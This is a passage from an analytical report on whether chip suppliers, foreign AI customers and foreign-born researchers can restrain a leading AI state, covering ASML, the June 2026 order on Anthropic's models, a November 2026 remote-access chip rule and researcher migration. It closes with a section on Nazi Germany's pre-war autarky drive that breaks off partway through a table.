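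American export law can stop ASML from selling to China, but it cannot make ASML sell to the United States. If the United States tried to coerce the Netherlands, the Dutch government could in principle forbid ASML's exports to Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants. The United States could respond by stopping shipments of light sources from San Diego. ASML could then not build new EUV machines, and it would lose its business in Taiwan and South Korea as well as in the United States.

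Sim and colleagues give several more reasons why the Dutch would hesitate:

- ASML has only a handful of customers for its best machines and learns from working with them, so losing one of its few key markets could ruin it.
- The Netherlands relies on the United States for its military security and on a financial system that the United States largely controls.
- Buyers would look for a way around ASML, as China has.
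- ASML is a private company, and a government that used it as a weapon might discourage others from building such firms in the Netherlands.

A Dutch refusal aimed only at the United States would also not affect most of the chips that American companies use, because those are made in Taiwan. To stop them, the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC too, punishing Taiwan, which had done nothing to them. Sim and colleagues conclude that a country in this position should use its leverage together with allies. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together could stop nearly all advanced chipmaking for the United States. But all five rely on American military protection to some degree, and each would be tempted to let the others bear the burden.

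In the test of restraint, then, the loss from a Dutch cutoff, L, is very large, but the chance that the Dutch would impose one, q, is small. The expected loss is therefore much smaller than ASML's monopoly suggests. It would rise if the United States made its allies fear it more than they feared losing its protection, for example by using force against one of them.

### How soon would a cutoff hurt?

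A cutoff stops new chips from arriving, but installed chips keep working. How soon the cutoff hurts depends on how long chips last, how fast the stock had been growing, and how quickly software improves.

Suppose a leading AI state has chips with a total computing power of 100. That total has doubled every year, which by some estimates is slower than AI computing power has grown recently, and each chip works for exactly five years. Because of the doubling, chips less than a year old provide 52 of the 100, and those in their last year provide only 3.

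The table shows what happens after a cutoff of chips, and after a cutoff of chipmaking machines that leaves existing factories producing 52 a year.

| Months after the cutoff | No cutoff | No new chips | No new machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 200 | 97 | 148 |
| 24 | 400 | 90 | 194 |
| 36 | 800 | 77 | 232 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 52 | 258 |

A state cut off from new chips still has 90% of its computing power after two years and half after four, so whatever ran on its AI systems before the cutoff can keep running for a long time. But after twelve months it has less than half the computing power it would have had with new chips. If it loses only the supply of chipmaking machines, it takes twice as long to fall that far behind.

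Better software can reduce the effect of losing chips. If it doubles the useful work each chip can do every year, the remaining 97 chips do as much after one year as 194 would have done before. Total useful work in this example keeps growing until the fourth year, then collapses as the largest group of chips wears out. Software progress might be slower in practice, because researchers need chips to test new software, and running more experiments would leave fewer chips for customers.

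How long the state keeps its lead also depends on how fast its rivals grow. Suppose a rival starts with 25, its supplies continue, its stock also doubles every year, and it gets the same software. It would overtake the state after about 22 months if the state gets no new chips, and after about 39 months if the state gets no new machines. A rival with its own supply problems would take longer. If its stock grew by 50% a year, as might happen to a country limited to older machines, it would overtake a state with no new chips after about 34 months.

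The shortage might limit new AI models before it affects existing services. Sim and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train leading models doubles about every five months. If the largest training run uses 5% of the state's stock on the day of the cutoff, at that pace the largest run would need all of that stock about 21 months later. Well before then, the developer would have to stop enlarging its models or take chips away from paying customers.

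The five-year chip lifetime matters most to the later rows of the table, and it could be too short or too long. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that AI chips lose value quickly because more efficient generations replace them. In a cutoff they would lose value more slowly, since no better chips would arrive and owners would have good reason to keep the old ones running. But chips that run day and night do break, and a state without new ones could repair them only with parts from other chips. A state that expected a cutoff could also buy extra chips beforehand.

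A supplier that withheld new machines would also have to stop servicing installed ones to get faster results. Judging from IO+'s estimate for Chinese factories, chip output would then begin to fall after 12 to 18 months, though modern EUV machines are more delicate than the older ones China uses and might fail sooner. Stopping mineral exports would usually take even longer to reduce output, because factories use small amounts of these minerals and can store them.

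A government that expected to benefit from an AI advantage within a few months would therefore have little to fear from a supply cutoff during that time. The threat is stronger against a government that needs several more years of growth in computing power to gain its advantage, because a cutoff would prevent most of that growth.

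## Do foreign customers have a hold on AI developers and their government?

Foreign customers probably have less power over a leading AI state than its foreign suppliers do. Customers could still restrain the United States if American AI developers needed their money and the government would change course to protect that income.

### Users and revenue

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, has most of its consumer use abroad but earns most of its revenue in the United States. In September 2025 the company said that nearly 80% of consumer use was abroad, with more use per person in South Korea, Australia and Singapore than in the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). American customers accounted for nearly two thirds of its 2025 sales of almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic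 IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which drew on a confidential copy of the company's share prospectus.

The gap between foreign use and foreign revenue arises because consumers bring in little. Subscriptions earned $789 million in 2025, while pay-per-use customers, mostly businesses, spent about $3.8 billion. A student in Seoul who talks to Claude every day on a free account adds to foreign use but not to foreign revenue.

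Anthropic's sales have since risen sharply, to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If foreign customers still paid about a third of that, they spent roughly $11 billion.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's owner, Alphabet, earn about half of their revenue abroad and Amazon nearly a third, but their annual reports do not show how much of this comes from AI:

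| Company | Period | Revenue from outside the United States | Why the share misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2025 | A little over a third | Leaves out the many foreign users who pay nothing |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2025 | 53% | Counts where the bill goes. Singapore had 18% of sales but under 2% of shipments |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 49% | Includes Windows, office software and games |
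| Alphabet (Google) | 2024 | 51% | Mostly advertising |
| Amazon | 2024 | 31% | Mostly shopping |

OpenAI was still a private company in 2025 and did not have to publish its sales by country. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called India its second-largest market by users that year, but in November the company began giving Indians a free year of its cheaper subscription.

These sums are small for the country as a whole. Microsoft and Alphabet together earned a little over $300 billion abroad in the years shown, about 1% of American income, and they would keep most of that in a foreign boycott of American AI. Anthropic's foreign sales, at the 2026 rate, are less than 0.1% of American income. If foreign customers do restrain the government, it is because particular companies and their investors would lose money and complain to it.

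### How a lost sale might reach the government

Anthropic could survive the loss of its foreign sales for a while. At the third-quarter rate, those sales would come to about $23 billion a year, and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

Anthropic's plans would be in more trouble. By November it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About half of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Those payments average more than $100 billion a year, while current revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the company has to keep growing fast or find investors to cover the difference.

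Investors could therefore lose more than a year's foreign sales if foreign markets closed. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. If investors expected those markets to close for good and cut the valuation by a tenth, they would lose $200 billion, about nine times the yearly sales at stake. But they could not force the company to fight for its foreign customers. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its public prospectus, describes a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

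Foreign customers are also scattered, and no single one can do much harm to a developer. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none brought in more than 10%, according to Financial Express (2026). The companies best placed to put pressure on Anthropic are American. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48% of its sales in the first half of the year through their cloud marketplaces, and they also supply much of its computing power. Foreign customers could match that pressure only if their governments organised them, for example by telling public bodies across the European Union to stop buying.

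Companies with foreign customers can lobby their government, and they have sometimes got what they wanted. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the computing power that most countries could import and given eighteen close allies preferential access. Nvidia and allies outside the favoured group objected publicly. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main provisions took effect. Commercial pressure probably helped, but the new president also had other reasons to discard his predecessor's rule.

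### The order of 12 June 2026

The best test so far came when the American government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5 to the public and gave trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person used either model. Officials had reportedly learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that could help hackers find flaws in software. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls the order the first American export control on specific AI models.

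The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a German engineer needed a licence in Ohio as well as in Berlin, and so did Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Many of them reached the models through software their employers had built, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a firm could break the rules if its systems automatically passed a foreign employee's request to Fable. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

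According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, businesses and public bodies in allied countries then lost access without warning, and usually without any remedy in their contracts. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. Foreign customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone else might switch off overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the ban showed the danger of relying on a handful of powerful AI tools, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Ban Sparks Global Concern*.

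The June order did little visible damage to Anthropic's finances. The company's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third. thezvi considers that a slowdown and attributes it to stronger rival models, unpopular releases, worries about how Fable stores customers' data and perhaps a summer lull, but does not mention the order. However, the order lasted less than three weeks and affected models that had been on sale for three days, so its effect is weak evidence of what a year without foreign customers would do.

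Anthropic did lobby, sending senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. One of its founders took part in talks with officials including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company was in a poor position to ask for favours, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk in March after a quarrel over military uses of its AI, and it was suing. A developer on better terms with the government might have got more or avoided the order altogether.

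It is much less clear why the government relented. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which suggests that officials got at least some of what they had asked for. If that was the main reason the government relented, foreign customers regained access because the security problem had shrunk, and their money had little influence on the decision.

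Pressure from allies and Anthropic may also have mattered, as may complaints from American customers, who had lost the models too. The order's clumsiness probably protected foreigners, because Anthropic could not cut them off without cutting off Americans. That protection may not last, because developers and their business customers now have good reason to record who is using a model and from where. Once they can do so, the government could exclude foreigners without affecting American voters and firms.

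Officials can also now step in earlier. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that an executive order in June 2026 set up a standing review of the most capable models before release, and that other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. A customer that officials reject at that stage has never paid anything, so its exclusion doesn't appear as a loss in anyone's accounts.

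### The November rule on remote access to chips

Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American-designed chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres abroad. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that route, effective 19 November. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this limit notably low.

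The US government imposed the rule even though it costs American companies business. The rule covers data centres that American companies run abroad, and it requires suppliers to ask about their customers' customers. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now generally need a licence, regardless of who uses them. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), expects immediate disruption for chip designers in some other countries, notably Israel, unless they already have American approval.

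Commercial interests still influenced the details. Data centres may keep serving Chinese companies that use the chips only to recommend products or content, as online shops do, if the chip exporter reports the arrangement. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, recipients with American parent companies are exempt from the new licence requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This protects some American revenue and pushes Malaysian customers towards renting computing power that the United States can more easily switch off.

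The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. It is unclear whether existing law allows all of the rule, since Congress had not passed a bill that would have given Commerce explicit power over remote access. Chip sellers and their foreign customers may therefore have a better chance in court than they had with the White House.

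### When foreign sales cost more than they bring

A developer that loses a foreign customer gets back the computing power that customer was using. If the developer already has idle chips, the freed computing power is worth nothing to it. If it is short of chips, it can serve someone else or run more of its own research, so it loses less than the revenue from that customer.

Suppose a developer uses 30 units of computing power to serve foreign customers, who pay 1 for each unit. (The numbers are invented.) Its loss when they leave depends on what a unit is worth in its next best use:

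| Value of a unit in its next best use | Lost foreign revenue | Value recovered | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 0 | Loses 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Loses 15 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 27 | Loses 3 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 36 | Gains 6 |

In the last row, the developer would do better to turn foreign customers away even if nobody asked it to. In practice, it would run its most promising experiments first, so each additional unit of compute it moved from foreign customers to experiments would be worth less. It would therefore probably reduce foreign sales before ending them.

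Computing power was scarce in 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of it on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under long-term ones, and this was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). With fewer foreign customers, Anthropic could have bought less of this expensive computing power.

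Some evidence also suggests that developers expect their own research to become the best use of their chips. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI systems to build better ones, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. If extra chips can do the work of additional researchers, using them in-house becomes more valuable, while foreign customers may be willing to pay no more than before.

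Some sales also help competitors. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months, came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These probably included other AI developers that trained their own models on Claude's answers. The foreign share of this revenue is unknown, but a government that wants to protect its country's lead would be glad to lose it.

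Developers have not reached the last row of the table. Anthropic kept selling abroad while it was short of chips, so it presumably valued those sales at least as much as the research it gave up. One reason is that research does not bring in money to cover this year's bills. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that many of the company's computing contracts cannot be cancelled, or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Those contracts also mean that in a glut of computing capacity, losing a foreign sale would cost Anthropic nearly the whole price, since it would still have to pay for the idle chips.

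Foreign customers therefore have the strongest hold on developers when developers have built too much capacity and need buyers, and the weakest when chips are scarce, AI systems do much of the research, and investors or the government will pay for that research without waiting for revenue from abroad. A developer in that position might not lobby against an order like the one of June 2026 at all.

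### Losing customers to Chinese models

The strongest commercial argument against cutting off foreign customers is that they may never come back. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, so a customer with enough chips can run a copy that no American official can withdraw. In July 2026 the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, warned that improvised American controls on AI models could help China.

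The Chinese models are worse, at least on some tasks, but they are close enough to attract customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole break-in once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so the practical gap may be smaller for a customer testing its own defences.

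An unreliable supplier can lose business even to a competitor with a worse product. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an ally, later paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. Building Galileo took well over a decade, but a company can move some of its work to a downloaded model in weeks. American developers could therefore lose customers for years because of a nineteen-day interruption.

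Foreign customers who leave American AI developers hurt the United States but do not necessarily restrain it. They leave one by one to protect themselves, and few would return in exchange for better American behaviour. Once they have gone, a second order like the one of June 2026 would cost American developers less than the first, because the developers would have fewer foreign customers to lose.

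Foreign customers who switch from American to Chinese models take on other risks. China could stop publishing its best models, and its proposed licences for large ones would make that easier. A European bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers will most likely use chips that Nvidia designed, so it will still depend on the United States for new ones. The bank's switch would deprive American developers of its payments but leave the American government with much of its power over the bank.

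## Do foreign-born researchers restrain a leading AI state, and for how long?

Foreign-born researchers do much of the work behind America's lead in AI, and that lead would suffer if they left. But their home governments can seldom make them leave, and the United States has accepted some loss of talent to pursue other goals. If AI systems take over more of the research, the United States may need far fewer of these researchers but depend more on each one.

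### How many top researchers come from abroad?

MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, identified top researchers by their papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. For the 2022 conference, it drew 186 papers at random and looked up the careers of their 867 authors. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines a person's origin as the country of their first degree, so someone born in Shanghai who went to college in Ohio counts as American.

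Americans were a minority of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Chinese and American graduates together made up 75%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), so the American share was about 37%.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traces what happened to the Chinese researchers in MacroPolo's first sample, from 2019. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives newer shares, which Patterson and Mallaby attribute to The Economist in *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, measures movement between countries.

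| Source | Who counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MacroPolo | Authors of a random sample of NeurIPS papers | American institutions had 59% in 2019 and 42% in 2022. Chinese ones had 11%, then 28% |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | The 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had graduated in China and worked in the United States | In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 were at Chinese ones |
| CFR, from The Economist | Researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2025 | 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones |
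| Stanford HAI | People outside China who have produced AI research, data or models | 220,520 were in the United States in 2025 |

CFR adds that researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. The Chinese and American shares would reach about 46% and 22%, roughly that ratio, if they changed as much in the next three years as in the last three. Part of the shift comes from people who never left China. Nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in the country in 2025, more than double the 2019 share, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

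China's lead over the United States depends on how one counts papers. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes three ways of counting those at a global AI conference. Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked first both when each institution got full credit for every paper its staff worked on and when only the lead author counted. When institutions shared the credit for each paper, mainland China received 28.1% of the total and the United States 28.3%.

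Conference authors may also be the wrong people to count. Companies made more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, and the leading companies disclose little about how they built them. The United States still produced about five notable models for every three from China, by Stanford HAI's figures, probably as much because of its chips as its researchers.

Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Its chart shows arrivals minus departures, however, so more departures may explain some of the fall. The figures appear to be monthly averages, and they drop from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. At that rate the country still gained about 300 people in 2025, which is very few compared with the 220,520 already there. Fewer arrivals would therefore take many years to shrink the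 workforce, though the people who no longer come include students who might have led the field a decade later.

### Why researchers restrain less than suppliers

A government that controls a supplier can stop all shipments at once and resume them when its terms are met. It can't do that with researchers, since India, for example, cannot order an engineer home from California. An engineer who does go home will have sold the house and moved the children, and is unlikely to return just because Washington gives way in a dispute.

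Home governments have more control over people who haven't left yet. In 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly held some of its employees' passports. But China has not tried to use its students as a bargaining threat. When Trump announced a trade deal in June 2025, he listed Chinese students' access to American universities among the things China would get. Most American allies are losing more AI researchers than they gain, according to NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, which counts authors in fifteen top journals and conferences. This makes it hard for them to threaten to withhold researchers.

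The risk of losing researchers also restrains a state only if breaking an agreement makes that loss more likely. Researchers move for pay, family, visas and interesting work, and most of those reasons would not change if the United States broke an agreement on AI.

Sheehan and Zhuang's study covered years when the United States held up Chinese researchers' visas and prosecuted some of them in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. Even so, only 13 of the 100 researchers in the study left the country in six years, or about 2.3% a year.

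If the United States had 1,000 top researchers, 380 of them from China, and an action it took against China doubled the rate at which the Chinese researchers left, it would lose about nine more people a year. A war over Taiwan might drive out many more at once, but the United States might well bar them from its laboratories itself if such a war began.

RIETI's *China in Transition* cites a March 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States were considering leaving. This probably overstates how many will leave, because unhappy people are more likely to answer such a survey and many who consider a move never make one.

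A single departure can still be a serious loss. One of the ten who went to Chinese institutions was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the main alternatives for foreign customers who no longer trust American AI. The United States has lost an important scientist to China before. In 1950 it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, and kept him under partial house arrest for five years. He then went to China in a deal that freed American prisoners and led its missile programme.

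China also needs returnees less than it once did. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of those whose careers they could trace, 53.5% had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. This is compatible with the 87 who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, because employees of a Chinese company who have been abroad will mostly be people who came back. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China, since 80 of the 356 had an American affiliation. Those 80 were also the most cited group.

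The risk of losing foreign researchers to a rival gives a leading AI state good reason to treat them well, but little reason to treat their home countries well.

### American visa changes since September 2025

The American government has not always treated the researchers well either. In September 2025 Trump signed a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker who was still abroad. The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers, and its fees had previously come to a few thousand dollars. The charge was to last a year unless extended, and officials could waive it for hires in the national interest.

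An H-1B visa usually lasts three years, so the charge comes to about $33,000 a year. An AI company that pays a researcher several hundred thousand dollars can afford that. For a university, it adds about half to the cost of a junior researcher's salary. Universities matter to the AI lead too, because professors train the next generation of researchers. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 40 of the 87 researchers who stayed are professors. In October, officials said the charge would not apply to most people already in the country who switched to an H-1B, such as foreign students. In December, the government changed the yearly H-1B lottery to favour better-paid jobs, which probably helps AI companies.

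The charge can explain little of the fall that Stanford HAI reports, because it took effect near the end of the period. But it shows a government accepting a loss of talent because it cared more about having less immigration and more jobs for Americans. The government softened the policy for the companies that build the leading AI systems and left universities to bear more of the cost. It made a similar exception in June 2026, when it let Anthropic's foreign staff use the company's newest models again before foreign customers could.

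### How much AI research can AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it runs a piece of work under human supervision. The figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on its models' ratings of the work.

In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that a staff survey about the models gave little evidence either way. It objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. But METR also made a criticism in the other direction, saying that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

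Claude makes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Yet in August Anthropic did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both can be true because writing code is only part of the work. If it takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because people would still have to do the other half. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic.

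OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. The company's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) adds that OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met.

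In an independent test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. ISN Systems' *Autonomous AI research is still far away* (2026) attributes the failures to a lack of creative problem solving and research judgement, and says the result contradicts OpenAI and Anthropic.

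The test by Kirgis and colleagues contradicts the companies' claims less than it may seem to. Both companies claim that AI does supervised work, and OpenAI refers to well-defined tasks, while the test left agents to decide how to answer an open question. The sample was also only two papers, and both companies have released stronger models since July. Still, the test and the companies' own figures suggest that AI can replace people who write code and run experiments sooner than people who choose the questions and judge the answers. If so, the United States would first stop needing many of its junior foreign engineers, but would still need the senior researchers whom NeurIPS counts are meant to capture.

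### Fewer researchers, each with more power

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a possible future in which AI keeps making research more efficient but people still set the direction of research, so a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would change both what foreign researchers could take with them if they left and what they could demand.

A laboratory with fewer researchers would lose fewer people who know its secrets. At the 2.3% a year in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would lose 23 a year to other countries, and one with 20 would lose about one every two years. The smaller laboratory could also afford to vet and pay its researchers much better. But each of them would know more of the whole project, and one person can be enough to give away a major secret. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the American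 atomic bomb project, passed its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union. A researcher who leaves would not take the chips or AI agents, however, so the knowledge would be worth much less in a country without comparable systems.

The people who stayed would have more leverage. Suppose AI does 95% of a laboratory's work, but people must approve all of it and the reviewers are already fully busy. If 38% of them walked out, output would fall by 38%, about as much as if AI had automated nothing. The laboratory could go ahead with some of the remaining work with less checking, but it would risk more mistakes.

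OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how strong that position can be. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. They succeeded because nearly all of them agreed and because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Foreign researchers who objected to American policy would have neither advantage. They come from many countries with different interests. A researcher on an H-1B visa who resigns usually has only 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, so the government may well have more power over that researcher than the reverse.

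Foreign-born researchers also may not want what their home governments want. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's Polish-born chief scientist, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A government racing for dominance might find his opposition harder to ignore than a protest from the Polish government, since OpenAI would struggle to replace him. But he was worried about the danger of the technology, not how the United States treats other countries.

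Foreign-born researchers have this leverage only as long as people have to choose the research questions and approve the results. Once AI systems can do both well, a walkout would do the laboratory almost no harm. The researchers could lose their leverage abruptly, because the last few people are indispensable until a machine can do their part of the work too.

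## Did Germany free itself from foreign supplies before going to war?

Before the Second World War, Nazi Germany tried to replace imports that an enemy could cut off with goods made at home, a policy called import substitution. It did not get close to autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. When it invaded Poland in September 1939, it still imported over 60% of its oil and nearly 80% of its rubber. Historians disagree about whether import substitution made the war easier to start.

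### Running out of foreign money

Germany's drive for autarky began with a shortage of foreign currency. After a banking crisis in July 1931, the government restricted the exchange of marks for other currencies. By early 1934 the country was importing more than it exported, and that July it stopped all payments on its foreign debts (Pfister 2022, *Die Wirtschaft in der Ära des Nationalsozialismus (bis 1939)*). A government in that position would normally let its currency fall, but Germany's leaders did not, because they feared inflation and because other countries' devaluations were already shrinking Germany's debts.

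Hjalmar Schacht, the central banker who became economics minister in 1934, introduced the New Plan. Under the plan, the central bank handed out foreign currency according to urgency and favoured importers of raw materials for rearmament. Schacht also expanded clearing agreements, which let two countries trade without using foreign currency. A Romanian farmer who sold wheat to Germany got lei from Romania's central bank, and a German firm that sold machines to Romania got marks from Germany's. The two banks then offset the sums against each other.

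By 1935 about 80% of German trade ran through agreements with individual countries, and imports had fallen from 15.8% of national income in 1928 to 6.1%. This fall, which came before Germany's main autarky programme began, overstated its independence, because the remaining imports were the ones it found hardest to replace and rearmament needed more of them. Evans, in *Autarky*, lists steel, rubber, petroleum, cotton and wool as the materials required for tanks, aircraft, lorries and uniforms. Germany was not self-sufficient in any of these.

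### Sanctions on Italy

German leaders also feared a blockade. The Allied blockade in the First World War led to the deaths of 300,000 to 400,000 civilians, according to a CIA review of Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, *The Economic Weapon* (2022). The League of Nations, founded after the war to keep the peace, made the threat of economic isolation its main weapon against aggressors.

The League first used economic sanctions against a large European power after Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Its members stopped lending to Italy and buying Italian goods, but they did not cut off oil. The United States, the largest oil producer, was not a member, and the Senate refused to let Roosevelt impose an oil embargo, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions a few weeks later.

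The sanctions failed, but Germany could not assume that future sanctions would also leave out oil. In April 1936, while the sanctions were still in force, Hitler put Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, in charge of raw materials and foreign currency. In May Göring told officials to judge every measure by whether it would allow an "assured waging of war", according to a Nuremberg trial transcript in the Mazal Library.

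### Hitler's memorandum

In August 1936 Hitler wrote a secret memorandum that became the basis of the Four-Year Plan. The memorandum, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler’s Confidential Memo on Autarky*, ends with orders that the army be ready for action and the economy ready for war within four years. Hitler also wanted fuel production to reach its final level within eighteen months, and he called the cost of materials made in Germany irrelevant.

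Hitler had considered two cheaper ways to prepare and rejected both. One was to stockpile imported materials, but he believed that no country could store enough for a war lasting more than about a year, and that copper in a warehouse was worth less than finished shells. The other was to save foreign currency, but Germany had owned large assets abroad during the First World War and had been unable to turn them into enough fuel, rubber, copper or tin.

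Hitler also acknowledged in the memorandum that autarky had limits, because German farms could not produce much more and Germany had no substitute for some of the raw materials it lacked. He therefore described self-sufficiency as temporary relief, and wrote that the lasting answer was to extend Germany's living space or its sources of food and raw materials. He was already planning for conquest when he launched the autarky programme, so its later failures cannot have given him the idea.

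### Fuel, rubber and iron ore

In October 1936 Hitler put Göring in charge of the plan. The table compares its targets with its results. The rubber and iron targets, and the output of both for 1936 and 1938, come from the historian Dietmar Petzina. The import shares for 1936 are approximate.

| | Oil and fuel | Synthetic rubber | Iron in German ore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned output | 4.3 million tonnes by 1940 | 120,000 tonnes | 5.5 million tonnes |
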